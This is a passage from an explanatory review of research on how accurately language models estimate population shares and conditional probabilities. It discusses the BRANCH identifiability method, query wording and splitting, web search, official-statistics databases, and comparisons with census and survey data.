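The first version of the paper reports 66.89% for BRANCH on Reddit. If that figure also holds for the later version, the overall score of 66.96% implies 67.09% on conversations, the same as when all traits are treated as independent. On Reddit, choosing case by case would then be barely better than always assuming dependence, and on conversations it would be no better than always assuming independence. Its main benefit would be not having to know in advance which assumption suits a text.

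### How often models assume independence

Zheng and colleagues also measured how often models drop an earlier attribute as a condition, treating the current attribute as conditionally independent of it. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4o dropped 28.03% of earlier attributes on average, compared with 40.74% for the annotators, so by this measure it kept too many dependencies. In the later version the figures are much closer, at 42.80% for the models and 45.81% for the annotators.

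Models and annotators may have dropped different conditions even though their rates were similar. If both had picked pairs at random at the later version's rates, they would have agreed on about 51% of the pairs.

The rates also don't measure how many attributes the models consider unrelated, because the BRANCH prompt allows a model to drop a condition to make a figure easier to find. The prompt gives no instruction for cases where dropping that condition would also change the share drastically, so a model could follow it and still make the mistake that the dependence step is meant to prevent. The autistic writer could be such a case, since the general figure for social anxiety is easier to find but only one-fifth as high.

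### Other estimates built from parts

An earlier experiment found no benefit from combining a model's answers this way. In *Let's Think Var-by-Var*, Xia, Lu and Eisner (2024) asked GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o, questions such as how much an Airbnb with at least two beds costs in Newark. The model first proposed up to four relevant variables, such as price, location and rating, and chose pairs likely to affect each other. It then estimated the marginal shares for each variable and the conditional shares for each pair.

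A program combined the answers into a joint distribution by looking for the one that came closest to satisfying all of them at once, even if some contradicted each other. BRANCH instead multiplies its answers in a fixed order. When the answers allowed more than one distribution, the program chose the most even one, which leaves two variables unrelated if no answer connects them.

Xia and colleagues compared the results with Airbnb listings and two surveys, using total variation distance:

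distance = ½ × Σ |estimated share − true share|

The sum covers every possible answer, such as each price band. A distance of 0.1 means that 10% of the cases would have to move to different bands to match the data.

| | Asking directly | Combining the parts |
|---|---|---|
| American Time Use Survey | 0.094 | 0.099 |
| Airbnb listings | 0.204 | 0.203 |
| World Values Survey | 0.166 | 0.163 |

Asking directly worked just as well. Xia and colleagues repeated the direct question and averaged the answers so that both methods used a similar number of model calls.

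They then changed some of the model's choices. Neither replacing up to two of its variables with random ones nor reversing up to three of the conditional questions made a significant difference to the average gap between the methods. The program knew which question the model was answering, so these reversals differ from the reversed-query mistake in the nurse example. Replacing the model's numbers with true shares from the data, however, brought the error down towards zero. Some of that improvement may be trivial, because the model often included a version of the original question among its parts.

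These results conflict less with those for BRANCH than they seem to. The questions had at most two conditions besides a city, year or country, and Xia and colleagues thought they were too easy for the model. BRANCH also had only a small lead on texts with few attributes.

In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) gave models the links in 80 published Bayesian networks, in fields from healthcare to finance, and asked only for the conditional probabilities. GPT-4o and the other non-reasoning models did better than a baseline that gave every outcome the same probability. They were evidently using the content of the questions, because they did little better than a random number generator when the researchers scrambled the variable names, so that a question about lung cancer might ask about construction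 time instead.

The models still beat the baselines when a probability depended on up to five other variables. This fits GPT-4o's fairly good score with every attribute dependent, and suggests that models can make some use of several conditions at once. However, equal probabilities are an easy baseline to beat, and the models may have seen these public networks in training. More reasoning did not reliably help, since the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3, a larger relative of o3-mini, both did worse than non-reasoning models.

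Language models may be weaker at deciding whether a link exists. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) tested a language model on benchmark networks with known causal links. Given two linked variables, the model identified the direction of the link correctly 93.3% of the time. When asked whether two variables were linked at all, it was right only 66.4% of the time, and on one network 43.9%, which is worse than tossing a coin. BRANCH also relies on a yes-or-no judgement about each pair, but these figures do not translate directly into error rates for it, because two variables can be correlated without either directly causing the other.

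Models can also connect attributes too strongly. *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (2025) found "unnatural" correlations among area, population and latitude in models' internal representations of places. If such correlations carry over into a model's answers, keeping a condition could distort an estimated share that would have been right without it. The study did not examine the estimates that models give to users.

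A model that ignores a link between traits may never have learned it, or may simply fail to apply it. *Eliciting associations between clinical variables from LLMs via comparison questions across populations* (2026) proposes an indirect test that could help distinguish the two. A model compares patients using an imprecise measurement of one variable and the value of a second. The more the second value affects its answers, the stronger the correlation it appears to assume. The calculation depends on the model combining the two pieces of information rationally, which is open to doubt.

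Even when a model takes a condition into account, its answer may be too extreme. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) asked people and eight reasoning models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely one everyday event was given another, such as worse traffic than usual given an accident on the highway. The eight models mostly agreed with people about very likely and very unlikely events, but they rarely gave answers in the middle of the scale. They included GPT-5 and Gemini 3, both newer than any model in the BRANCH experiments. Raising the reasoning effort did not significantly change the models' median answers on the 30 items tested.

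That experiment used human opinion as the standard of comparison, because nobody knows the true frequency of such events. If models treat population shares the same way, they would have trouble estimating a conditional share like the 50% for social anxiety. Answering 90% would give 1.8 times the correct count, and answering 10% would give a fifth of it.

Averaging several attempts can reduce errors that vary between attempts, but it cannot remove errors the attempts share. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gave small models six strategies for estimation problems, including working down from a national total, as BRANCH does, and working up from a single person or object. Errors the models shared on the same problem limited the benefit of combining their answers.

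Averaging several runs of BRANCH seems to help more when each run also repeats the early choices. In the first version of their paper, Zheng and colleagues ran GPT-4o five times on 31 posts. When they repeated only the answers to the queries, the averaged counts came within range 66.22% of the time, about the same as a single run. When they repeated the whole process, including the selection of attributes and the decisions about dependence, this rose to 74.32%. Each run could then leave out a different attribute or miss a different link, so some of the mistakes cancelled. The improvement amounts to only six of the 74 reference answers.

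## Experiments on how the question is worded and looked up

BRANCH's queries get longer as the model works through its list of attributes, because a condition kept early can reappear in every later query. Keeping conditions avoids the error of wrongly treating attributes as independent, but it can make a query too specific.

### How counts fall to 1

Zheng and colleagues noticed that o3-mini's queries often repeated information, and that its most specific queries often led to a count of 1, meaning nobody else in the world fits the description.

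An invented example shows how repetition could have this effect. One of the 3,520 female nurses in the example city writes that she works nights, sleeps during the day, finishes work in the morning and is usually awake at 3 a.m. The first remark nearly implies the other three, so the correct answer to the query for each of those three is close to 100%. A model that treats each remark as a new restriction might estimate 10%.

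| Query | Correct answer | Model's answer | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of the city's women nurses THAT work nights | 30% | 30% | 1,056 |
| Percentage of the city's women nurses who work nights THAT sleep during the day | Nearly 100% | 10% | 106 |
| Percentage of the city's women nurses who work nights and sleep during the day THAT finish work in the morning | Nearly 100% | 10% | 11 |
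| Percentage of the city's women nurses who work nights, sleep during the day and finish work in the morning THAT are awake at 3 a.m. | Nearly 100% | 10% | 1 |

The model has kept every condition, as it should, but it has mistaken a long question for one with a small answer.

BRANCH's instructions push the model towards narrow queries. The prompt for the first query, which asks for a number of people, says "Be specific in your query". It also tells the model to allow for a writer who has only just moved to a place, since new residents are a smaller group than the whole population. A town's population is easy to find, but the number of people who recently moved there is much harder. Later queries must include all the key implications of the new attribute.

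To reduce the repetition, Zheng and colleagues showed o3-mini the queries it had already written for the same text. It then repeated itself less, but they changed several of its prompts, so it is unclear how this change alone affected its counts. Showing it earlier queries also can't help with a detail that is new but very unusual, such as having two knee injuries.

### Simplifying a query

BRANCH can also simplify an over-specific query after the model has answered it. o3-mini simplifies the query and answers again if it gives its first answer a confidence score below 0.55. GPT-4o instead judges in a separate prompt whether its answer is roughly correct, and is told to reject it only if it is very likely wrong. Because the rules differ, o3-mini's higher rate of simplification (35.86%, against 6.56% for GPT-4o) is not evidence that it gives worse answers.

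The prompt for simplifying a query suggests either replacing a city with its country or making the attribute more general. The table shows each edit applied to the same query, again with invented figures.

| | Query | True share | Women nurses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Percentage of the city's women nurses THAT work nights on a children's ward | 1.5% | 53 |
| After changing the place | Percentage of the country's women nurses THAT work nights on a children's ward | 1.2% | 42 |
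| After generalising the attribute | Percentage of the city's women nurses THAT work nights | 30% | 1,056 |

Changing the place can raise or lower the share, often only slightly. Generalising the attribute can only raise it, because everyone who works nights on a children's ward also works nights. Here it makes the count 20 times too high, so the nurse would seem much harder to identify than she is. The prompt includes an instruction to avoid edits that severely change the query, but the model has to apply it without having either share.

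A query can lose detail even before this step. The woman in the Townsbridge post is on maternity leave, but the query is for the percentage of the town's technology workers who are mothers. BRANCH lets the model substitute a trait that a remark implies if that trait is easier to estimate, and the prompt lists parenthood as an example. Most mothers are not on maternity leave at any given time, so even a correct percentage would make the count too high.

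Without query simplification, o3-mini's score fell from 72.61% to 68.70%, a difference of 9 of the 230 reference answers. Simplifying the queries therefore helped overall, despite the lost detail, but the gain is small for a step that rewrites more than one query per text on average. Many of the rewrites probably changed the count without moving it into or out of the accepted range, and some may have made a good count worse. Even without this step, o3-mini scored much higher with BRANCH than with chain-of-thought (59.13%).

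### Splitting a query into parts

GPT-4o split 12.5% of its queries into easier parts. When Zheng and colleagues removed this step, its score fell from 66.96% to 63.91%, or 7 fewer answers within range out of 230. The whole loss seems to come from Reddit posts. If the first version's Reddit score still applies, removing the step lowered the number of Reddit answers within range from 101 to 92 out of 151, but raised the number for chatbot conversations from 53 to 55 out of 79.

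Splitting should clearly help with exact ages, for example. When asked what share of people are 32, a model may recall the census figure for ages 30 to 34 and give that instead. That answer would be about five times too high, enough to use up the margin that range accuracy allows.

Splitting can also introduce errors. For a writer who mentions a wife, the model is prompted to take the percentage of people who are married and divide it by the number of genders. Halving makes sense if the writer's gender is unknown, since roughly half of married people have a wife. But if the query is already limited to men, nearly all the married ones have a wife, so halving makes the estimate about half what it should be.

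In the Townsbridge case, Zheng and colleagues suggest answering the query about mothers by multiplying the share of the town's technology workers who are women by the share of its working women who are mothers. Published figures are easier to find for both shares. But the second share isn't limited to technology workers, so the calculation assumes that women in technology are mothers as often as other working women. A model can therefore correctly decide to keep a condition and still introduce an independence error through how it words one of the shares.

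Newer models also benefit from splitting, at least when they estimate populations. In *Same Place, Different Answer*, Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026) asked three GPT models, without access to published figures, for the populations of census tracts in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. In separate calls, they asked about the block groups that make up each tract. The table shows the factor by which a typical tract estimate was wrong when the model answered once in each of three runs, when it answered 12 times, and when its block group estimates were added up.

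| | Tract, average of 3 answers | Tract, average of 12 answers | Sum of block groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 1.20 | 1.19 | 1.14 |
| gpt-6-luna | 1.32 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| gpt-5.4 | 1.34 | 1.30 | 1.23 |

Adding up a model's estimates for the block groups in a tract helped more than repeating the question about the whole tract. Shah and colleagues explain that the models' answers are biased towards a typical size for that kind of area, so estimates for unusually large tracts tend to be too low. Asking about each block group makes use of the number of block groups and some knowledge about each one. The same bias can make the sum too large when a tract has many block groups. In tracts with six or seven, the sum typically exceeded the model's direct estimate for the tract by 24% to 44%.

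The models estimated block groups less accurately when one prompt asked for a tract and all its block groups together. The answers added up, but the typical error for a block group rose from a factor of 1.20 to 1.26 for gpt-6.1-sol, and it also rose for the other two models. The models tended to choose a total and divide it up instead of estimating each part. This somewhat supports BRANCH's use of separate prompts.

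These results apply more directly to queries such as the share of students who study computer science or business, where each part is a real group that the model may have information about, than to dividing an age band by five, which adds no such information.

Shah and colleagues also found that whether a prompt calls a place a tract or a block group affects the estimate. Sixty of their tracts contain only one block group, so the two are the same place. Yet the models' estimates were typically 17% to 29% lower when the prompt called the place a block group, a small difference next to a factor of five. The prompts gave the same location and land area, and differed only in the type of area, its official code and its description.

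### Answers in the wrong format

Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters sometimes made simpler mistakes, such as giving a percentage when the query asked for a population, or splitting a query without saying how to combine the parts. If a model answers 0.02 instead of 200,000 for the number of adults in a city, the resulting count is ten million times too low.

Zheng and colleagues stopped the Llama models from adding parts that could sum to more than 1, and also added checks for these models. A program reran the query step until the query contained "percent", "population" or "number", and checked that populations were greater than 1 and shares less than 1. Range checks miss some mistakes. If a model writes 0.5 to mean half a percent, the answer passes the check, but the program reads it as 50% and the count becomes 100 times too high.

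### Adding web search

Looking up each answer should help if a model's main weakness is its memory for statistics. Zheng and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, keeping its earlier decisions about attributes and dependence. They sent each query to Google or Bing and gave GPT-4o between 10 and 100 snippets, the short extracts shown under each search result. They also tried the full text of the first ten pages, and the ten snippets out of 100 whose words best matched the query. If GPT-4o found nothing relevant, it answered from memory. They also tested Perplexity, a commercial search engine that writes its own answers with a language model.

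The best search system came within range for 67.39% of the 230 reference answers, compared with 66.96% for BRANCH without search, a difference of one answer. Most of the search systems did worse than BRANCH without search.

For 71.30% of the queries, the first ten documents contained no evidence, so GPT-4o often had to rely on the same memory it would have used without search. That explains why the scores are similar, but not why search failed to help when it did find evidence. If the queries without evidence were spread evenly, about three-quarters of texts with four attributes would still have had at least one query with evidence. The figures GPT-4o found must therefore have worsened its estimates about as much as they improved them.

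A correct statistic can lead to a wrong answer. In an example from the paper, one query was for the percentage of college students in their second year, which is about 25%. A snippet gave a 90% first-year retention rate at one university, and this distorted GPT-4o's answer. A retention rate is the share of first-year students who return the next year, so it doesn't show how students are divided among the years.

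The other query asked what percentage of women in the United States have experienced domestic violence. GPT-4o answered 1.3%, the figure in a snippet citing a report from 2000, but that figure covered only the past year. Zheng and colleagues put the correct lifetime figure at 25% to 30%, so the answer was about 19 to 23 times too low. An error that large makes the final count fail unless another error cancels it.

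Search also reintroduced format errors, because the snippets sometimes gave only a percentage for a query about population size, or only a number of people for a query about a percentage.

A system with a good average score could still give a few answers that would badly mislead a user. In the first version of the paper, which tested only Reddit posts, Google with full pages had the best range accuracy of the search systems, at 68.21%. But its worst log error was 20.15, which means the estimate was off by a factor of more than a million. The worst log error for BRANCH without search was 10.88, a factor of about 1,900.

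Perplexity's larger version gave a higher count than BRANCH for 66.89% of the Reddit posts in that version. Of the counts it corrected, 83.33% had been too low. But its counts were too high for 15.32% of the reference answers, compared with 9.93% for BRANCH. Perhaps it tended to find figures for broader groups than the query described, which would improve accuracy when a model's answer is too low and reduce it otherwise.

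### Memory, wording or lookup

Zheng and colleagues tested whether search did poorly because the queries were too narrow to look up. They simplified all the queries before searching, but in the first version of the paper, the resulting counts were still worse than those from BRANCH without search.

They then treated all attributes as independent, which leaves short queries such as the percentage of people with social anxiety. With ten documents per query, the counts came within range 54.78% of the time, the same as GPT-4o had scored with independent attributes and no search. Short queries are easier to look up, but they leave out the links between attributes, and search did not make up for that.

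GPT-4o therefore probably has more trouble turning a set of attributes into questions that have answers, and recognising whether a figure answers the question, than it does from lacking access to published numbers. In the first version of the paper, when it answered queries written by the annotators from memory, it was off by 17.11% on average, a small error compared with those that make a count fail.

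The information may exist even when a search finds no evidence. The annotators often needed several searches to work out one share, breaking it into parts and combining figures from different places. A system that searches once and reads the first results cannot do this. Useful figures may also be in statistical databases whose contents never appear in search snippets.

### Official statistics in 2026

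More recent models can query such databases directly, but they still make similar mistakes. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (Lageweg, Goes and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on more than 2,000 tables from Statistics Netherlands, the Dutch national statistics office. The models had to turn questions in English or Dutch into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. One question was how many pupils small Roman Catholic primary schools had on average in 2003 and 2004.

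In one test the models received the correct table or tables. In the other they received the five tables that a separate search program ranked highest, which included everything needed for 65% of the English questions and 56% of the Dutch ones. The scores below measure how well the numbers a model returned matched the correct ones, from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match). Missing and extra numbers both lower the score.

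| | English, correct tables given | English, tables from search | Dutch, correct tables given | Dutch, tables from search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.19 |

Finding the right table made a large difference, but even with the right table, the models often chose the wrong conditions. GPT 6 left out an expected condition in 17.7% of its English queries. When a model missed a condition, it usually substituted a wrong one. The database then returns a correct number for a different group or period, much as the snippet on domestic violence gave a correct rate for the wrong length of time.

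Asking several models would not remove all these errors, because all four models chose wrong conditions on 45 of the 307 English questions that they all answered. Questions about proportions, which are closest to BRANCH's queries, were among the hardest. Most of the queries for them used the correct table, but the models still had trouble selecting the right data. The English test had only 20 such questions, so their exact difficulty ranking is uncertain.

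Lageweg and colleagues also report much lower scores for exact matches, with no model above 16%. These scores make the problem look worse than it is, because a query could return the right number and still fail for leaving out a column the question never mentioned.

The Dutch benchmark differs from the BRANCH experiments in two ways. Its questions are easier in that they all have answers in the tables the researchers generated them from, whereas many BRANCH queries have no published answer. But the models had only one attempt at each query, while an agent, a system that acts in several steps, could look at the result and try again.

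Some agents already revise their searches as they go. *PublicAgent* (2025) describes one that searches government data collections and widens the area from a county to its state if no dataset fits. BRANCH makes the same kind of edit, but does so when the model has low confidence in its answer rather than when a search fails. The search agent in *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration* (2026) can see how many documents match each condition, separately and in combination, which helps it find the condition that excludes too much and loosen only that one. In the children's ward example, such an agent might find that the ward condition is too narrow, loosen it, and keep the city.

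Other agents could work without a published figure. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) includes one that downloads American census survey data as summary tables and as microdata, which are individual records with identifying details protected. With microdata, a program can select the female nurses in an area and count how many have another attribute, even if no table combines these traits. The downloads explain every variable and can include margins of error, which could prevent some misreadings. The method works only for attributes that the survey covers, and a sample may contain very few people with a rare combination.

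The 2025 result therefore still holds for the method that Zheng and colleagues tested, which was to run one search per query and read the results. The Dutch benchmark suggests that current models would still pick some wrong figures from a database. However, it does not show whether an agent that retries its searches and counts survey records would now do better on the BRANCH texts than a model answering from memory. Finding out would require a new test on the same texts, with the same choice of attributes.

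## Estimates compared with census and survey data

A model can give a wrong number even when the query is sound. To test the estimates alone, researchers write the questions themselves and compare the model's answers with census or survey data, so mistakes in choosing attributes or wording queries don't affect the results.

### Single shares in the BRANCH experiments

Zheng and colleagues had o3-mini and GPT-4o answer the annotators' queries about one attribute at a time, such as the percentage of people in Townsbridge who work in technology. The average error was 16.60% of the correct share for o3-mini and 17.45% for GPT-4o, which is close to GPT-4o's result in the first version of the paper. For example, answering 25% when the true share is 30% is an error of 17%.

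Even if a model overestimated each of four shares by 17%, the count would be only 1.9 times too high, well within a factor of five. Yet BRANCH's counts fell outside that range for 27% of the reference answers with o3-mini and 33% with GPT-4o. Mistakes in attribute selection explain part of the gap, and BRANCH's own queries often have several conditions. The average error may also be small even if some answers are far too low. If one answer in six were 20 times too low and the rest were perfect, the average error would be only about 16%.

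Zheng and colleagues point out that these errors are smaller than the average margin of error in census data, which they put at 24.79% for the 100 groups on which they had tested their annotators. But those groups averaged more than four attributes each, and a survey reaches few people in a group that narrow. Official figures for a single attribute usually have smaller margins, so the comparison makes the models' estimates look better than they are.

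The queries also needed answers that someone could look up, and a model is more likely to have learned a published figure.

### Ten datasets on the American population

Models do much worse in a larger test. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) compared their answers with ten US datasets on subjects such as income, health, drug use, household wealth, political views and arrests. Each of its 169 tasks breaks one trait down by one or more others. Seventy-five tasks have a single condition, such as marijuana use by age. The other 94 have two to five conditions, such as diabetes by age, sex and income, and the answer is always yes or no.

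The researchers question the models in two ways. In one, the model answers as a person would. The prompt asks whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana and lists "yes" and "no" as lettered options, and the researchers record the probability the model gives each letter as its next word. If "yes" has a probability of 0.01 and "no" has 0.03, the model's estimate of the share is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03) = 25%. They repeat this with the letters in different orders and average the results, since models can favour an option because of its position.

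The alternative is to ask for the probability directly. The model chooses from 22 options: 0%, 100% and twenty bands of five percentage points each. Plečko and colleagues take the middle of the chosen band as the answer. Asking directly is closer to what BRANCH does, although BRANCH lets the model give any number.

To compare the model's shares Q with the true shares P, they add up the gaps:

distance = Σₓ P(x) × Σᵧ |P(y|x) − Q(y|x)|

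Here x is a group, such as people aged 16, and y is a possible answer. Larger groups count for more. For a yes-or-no question, the distance is twice the average gap between the model's "yes" share and the true one, because the gap in the "no" share is always the same size.

The distance then becomes a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × max(0, 1 − model's distance / baseline distance)

The baseline assumes no knowledge of the subject and gives every option the same probability, which is 50% for a yes-or-no question. For yes-or-no questions, Plečko and colleagues also try a flat 0%, or a flat 100% if most people have the trait, and use whichever baseline is closer to the truth. A model scores 0 if it does no better than the baseline and 100 if its answers match the survey to within sampling error.

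The table gives the best average scores among the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

| | One condition | Two to five conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Answering as a person would | 22 | 17 |
| Stating a probability | 41 | 33 |

Extra conditions seem to make the questions harder, but the tasks with several conditions also differ from the others in other ways. They come from only four of the datasets, and all use the stricter baseline. Scores show no clear trend between two and five conditions, though there are few tasks at each level. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) provides better evidence that narrow groups are harder, although it tested predictions of ratings rather than population shares. A model predicted how demographic groups would rate items in a dataset, and its error rose steadily as the groups became more specific.

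The models did best on arrests, census questions, university degrees and occupations. Government websites publish the exact tables behind the questions for three of these subjects, but a check for memorised questions found no sign that memory explained the scores. Most models did only slightly worse on the 118 tasks that mention sex or race, so training against bias doesn't explain the low scores.

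### A constant guess at the average

Plečko and colleagues also scored a constant guess, which ignores the conditions and gives every group the average for the whole population. For diabetes by age and income, it gives the same rate to every age and income group. On 63 of the tasks with two or three conditions, this guess scored 46. They tested two OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o4-mini, on the same 63 tasks. Both did better than the open-weight models, but they conclude that every model's score would be close to 0 if the constant guess were the baseline.

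A model can score lower than a guess that ignores all differences between groups. In an invented example, 10% of younger adults and 30% of older adults have a trait, and the two groups are the same size. The best answer without any knowledge is 0%, which is wrong by 20 points on average. A constant guess of 20% is wrong by 10 points for each group and scores 50. A model that answers 25% and 45% gets the difference between the groups exactly right but scores only 25, because both answers are 15 points too high.

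Answering every query with the population average amounts to treating every attribute as independent. This constant guess scores high, which seems to conflict with the BRANCH experiments, where GPT-4o did much better when it accounted for links between attributes.

There are two likely reasons. The constant guess uses the exact average from the survey, whereas a model answering from memory has to estimate it. The links between traits in these tasks, such as the one between education and high blood pressure, are also probably weaker than those in a Reddit post by a student or a nurse, so ignoring them adds less error. The result suggests that the models' typical error was at least about as large as the typical difference between one group and the whole population, but it is not a reason for BRANCH to drop its conditions.

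Web search didn't raise the scores. Plečko and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 web access for eleven tasks on which it had scored 0, most of them about marijuana use, and it scored 0 on all eleven again. BRANCH had gained almost nothing from search either. But some improvement may not show up, because scores cannot fall below 0. For example, a model whose error fell from three times the baseline's to one and a half times would still score 0.

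### Statistics that nobody has published

In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out memorised answers by creating statistics that are unlikely to appear anywhere. They used job advertisements from the website Glassdoor, company finances from PitchBook, and a national health survey called NHANES. A program picked up to three conditions at random and calculated a figure for the records that met them. One example is the average weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a certain level.

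The researchers kept a group only if it had enough records and its figure differed from the overall figure by at least 5% and by more than its standard error, so a model can't get these questions right by repeating the overall average. Of the 178 statistics, 19 have no conditions, 53 have one, 60 have two and 46 have three.

Renda and colleagues judged models' estimates by comparing them with estimates calculated from a few records drawn at random from the group. They found that the models were about as accurate as a sample of five records. The table shows how often o4-mini came closer to the truth than samples of different sizes.

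| Records in the sample | Job advertisements | Company finances | Health survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.0% | 50.8% | 74.3% |
| 10 | 21.7% | 50.8% | 59.5% |
| 20 | 13.0% | 49.2% | 47.3% |
| 30 | 8.7% | 50.8% | 37.8% |

On the health survey, the closest of the three to BRANCH's subject matter, o4-mini's estimates were as accurate as those from a sample of 10 to 20 people. On the company data, larger samples were no harder for the model to beat than smaller ones. This may be because a few firms that have raised enormous sums distort the average of any small sample.

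Many of these statistics are averages, such as salaries or weights, and five records give a much better estimate of an average than of the share of people with a rare trait. If people's weights have a standard deviation of 20 kg, the average of five people typically falls within about 9 kg of the true average. But if 1% of a group has some trait, a sample of five will probably include nobody with it. The method that Renda and colleagues used to turn a sample into an estimate then gives (0 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 14%. A model that answered 5% would be closer than the sample, even though its answer was five times too high.

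Renda and colleagues' experiment is evidence that models have trouble estimating unpublished figures for unusual groups. It doesn't measure how much each extra condition adds to the error in a share, because the results aren't reported separately for shares and averages, or for different numbers of conditions.

All the models tended to overestimate, and their confidence only weakly predicted their accuracy. Changing the instructions or the answer format had little effect on the size of the errors. The estimates were still useful when combined with data. Updating o4-mini's estimate with five sampled records gave a better estimate than using the five records alone in about 70% of cases.

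### Why the results differ

GPT-4o and o3-mini were tested in both the single-attribute test and OpenEstimate, so a difference in models cannot explain why the results look good in one and poor in the other. A difference in models may explain some of the low scores reported by Plečko and colleagues, who mostly tested small models. But they also tested o4-mini, which is newer than o3-mini, and it also did not clearly outperform the constant guess.

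The measure of error matters more. Zheng and colleagues divide each error by the true share, while Plečko and colleagues compare it with the error of an uninformed answer. Each hypothetical answer in the table below is 17% too low, so the true count would be only 1.2 times a count based on that answer. The last column gives each answer's score on Plečko and colleagues' scale if the question were about a single group.

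| True share | Model's answer | Error in points | Closest uninformed answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 15 | 100% | 0 |
| 60% | 50% | 10 | 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 25% | 5 | 50% | 75 |
| 6% | 5% | 1 | 0% | 83 |

A model could have the error rate that Zheng and colleagues report and still score 0 on many questions. Percentage error is more relevant for BRANCH, which multiplies shares. The effect of an error also depends on which answer the post gives. If 90% of a group has health insurance and the model estimates 75%, the count for a post by an insured person loses almost no accuracy. For a post by an uninsured person, the model would use 25% instead of 10%, and the count would be 2.5 times what it should be.

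The five-point bands work poorly for very rare traits. If 0.3% of people have a trait and a model picks the correct band, 0% to 5%, its answer is recorded as 2.5%, about eight times the true share. The low scores on such questions may therefore reflect the list of options more than the model's knowledge, a problem BRANCH doesn't have. But the scores don't show that a model could tell 0.3% from 3%.

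Results also depend on how the model is asked. Plečko and colleagues got scores almost twice as high when the model stated a probability as when it answered like a person. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found the same tendency in most general-purpose models, but not in models trained to imitate human behaviour. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) puts the problem most strongly in its title.

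Estimates from simulated respondents may be wrong partly because a model playing a respondent keeps giving the most typical answer. If 60% of a group would say yes, a model that always chooses the more likely answer will put the share at 100%. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports that simulated answers bunched on one or two options, while people's answers spread across the scale. When asked how often they walked, 85% of the simulated respondents chose "a few times a week". Results from simulated respondents therefore probably understate how well a model would answer BRANCH's queries, which ask for a percentage.

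Finally, the tests differ in whether they check for variation between groups. A query about technology workers in one town has a single condition, the place, and a model could often come close by giving the national share. OpenEstimate excludes groups that resemble the whole population, and comparing a model with the constant guess shows how much of its score reflects knowledge of differences between groups. A good result on single attributes is therefore evidence that a model knows roughly how common a trait is, but much weaker evidence that it knows how common the trait is among, say, women nurses in their fifties.

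### Models from 2026

Newer models can partly predict how groups differ, at least when they are given the overall level. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) gave two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the national result for a survey question and asked how a group defined by characteristics such as age, sex, education or region had answered.

The 400 opinion survey results included 382 differences between a group and its country that were too large to be sampling noise. The Claude models got the direction of about 80% of these differences right, when answers that repeated the national figure are counted as half right. When their estimates differed from the national figure, they were in the right direction 87% to 88% of the time.

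Imam measured error with total variation distance, as Xia and colleagues did. On 2,145 group results from recent surveys, using the national figure as the estimate for every group gave an error of 0.0506. The Claude models had errors between 0.0372 and 0.0388, about a quarter lower. They also did slightly better than a method that assumes the group's previous gap from the national figure hasn't changed (0.0405).

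These models therefore beat a constant guess, whereas the models that Plečko and colleagues tested did not clearly do so. However, the models that beat it were given the national figure, which a BRANCH model answering from memory does not have. Most of the 2,145 results also came from questions that earlier surveys had asked. It may be better for a tool like BRANCH to look up the national share, which is usually easy to find, and have the model adjust it for the group. That would also avoid searching for a figure so specific that nobody has published it.

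Models do far worse when they have to role-play members of each group. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with the World Values Survey on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people. It divided respondents into almost 700 groups by country, age, sex, education and other characteristics. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and several open-weight models, some in versions with extra training.

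Da Silva and colleagues scored each model on how close its answers came to each group's survey answers, and separately on whether the same pairs of groups were similar or different in the survey and in the model's answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the median score was about 0.83 for closeness but about 0.06 for the pattern of differences. The score for the pattern was the weakest part of the result in 159 of 164 combinations of model, question and way of asking. Some models' answers varied between groups as much as the survey's did, or more, but rarely between the right groups.

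If a model's estimates vary with a condition in the wrong way, BRANCH would get a better estimate by dropping the condition. However, three of the four questions in this test are about attitudes, and occupations or illnesses may have stronger and better-known links to other traits.

Broad differences in health seem to be easier for models to estimate. In *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026), a Gemini model and a GPT model generated survey answers for Colorado and Mississippi. Both reproduced Colorado's healthier profile, though they exaggerated it somewhat. But both greatly underestimated the share of people without health coverage, which would make an uninsured person seem easier to identify than they are.

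It is hard to tell how much of this knowledge comes from remembering published tables. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) describes a test that asked three models to give the published results of the General Social Survey, an American survey of social attitudes, only if they recalled them. In every run, all three answered that they did not. A model's account of its own memory is weak evidence, and a model can estimate roughly how people answer a question without recalling a particular table.

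### Training on published shares

If models lack these figures, training them on more data might help. Plečko and colleagues tested this on two small models, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). They sampled 2,500 people from the survey on drug use and 2,500 from a health survey, then had another model write a short story about each person. One story describes a 22-year-old man who works in a bookshop and has never smoked or used drugs. The stories contain the right proportions of smokers and non-smokers at each age, but never state a percentage.

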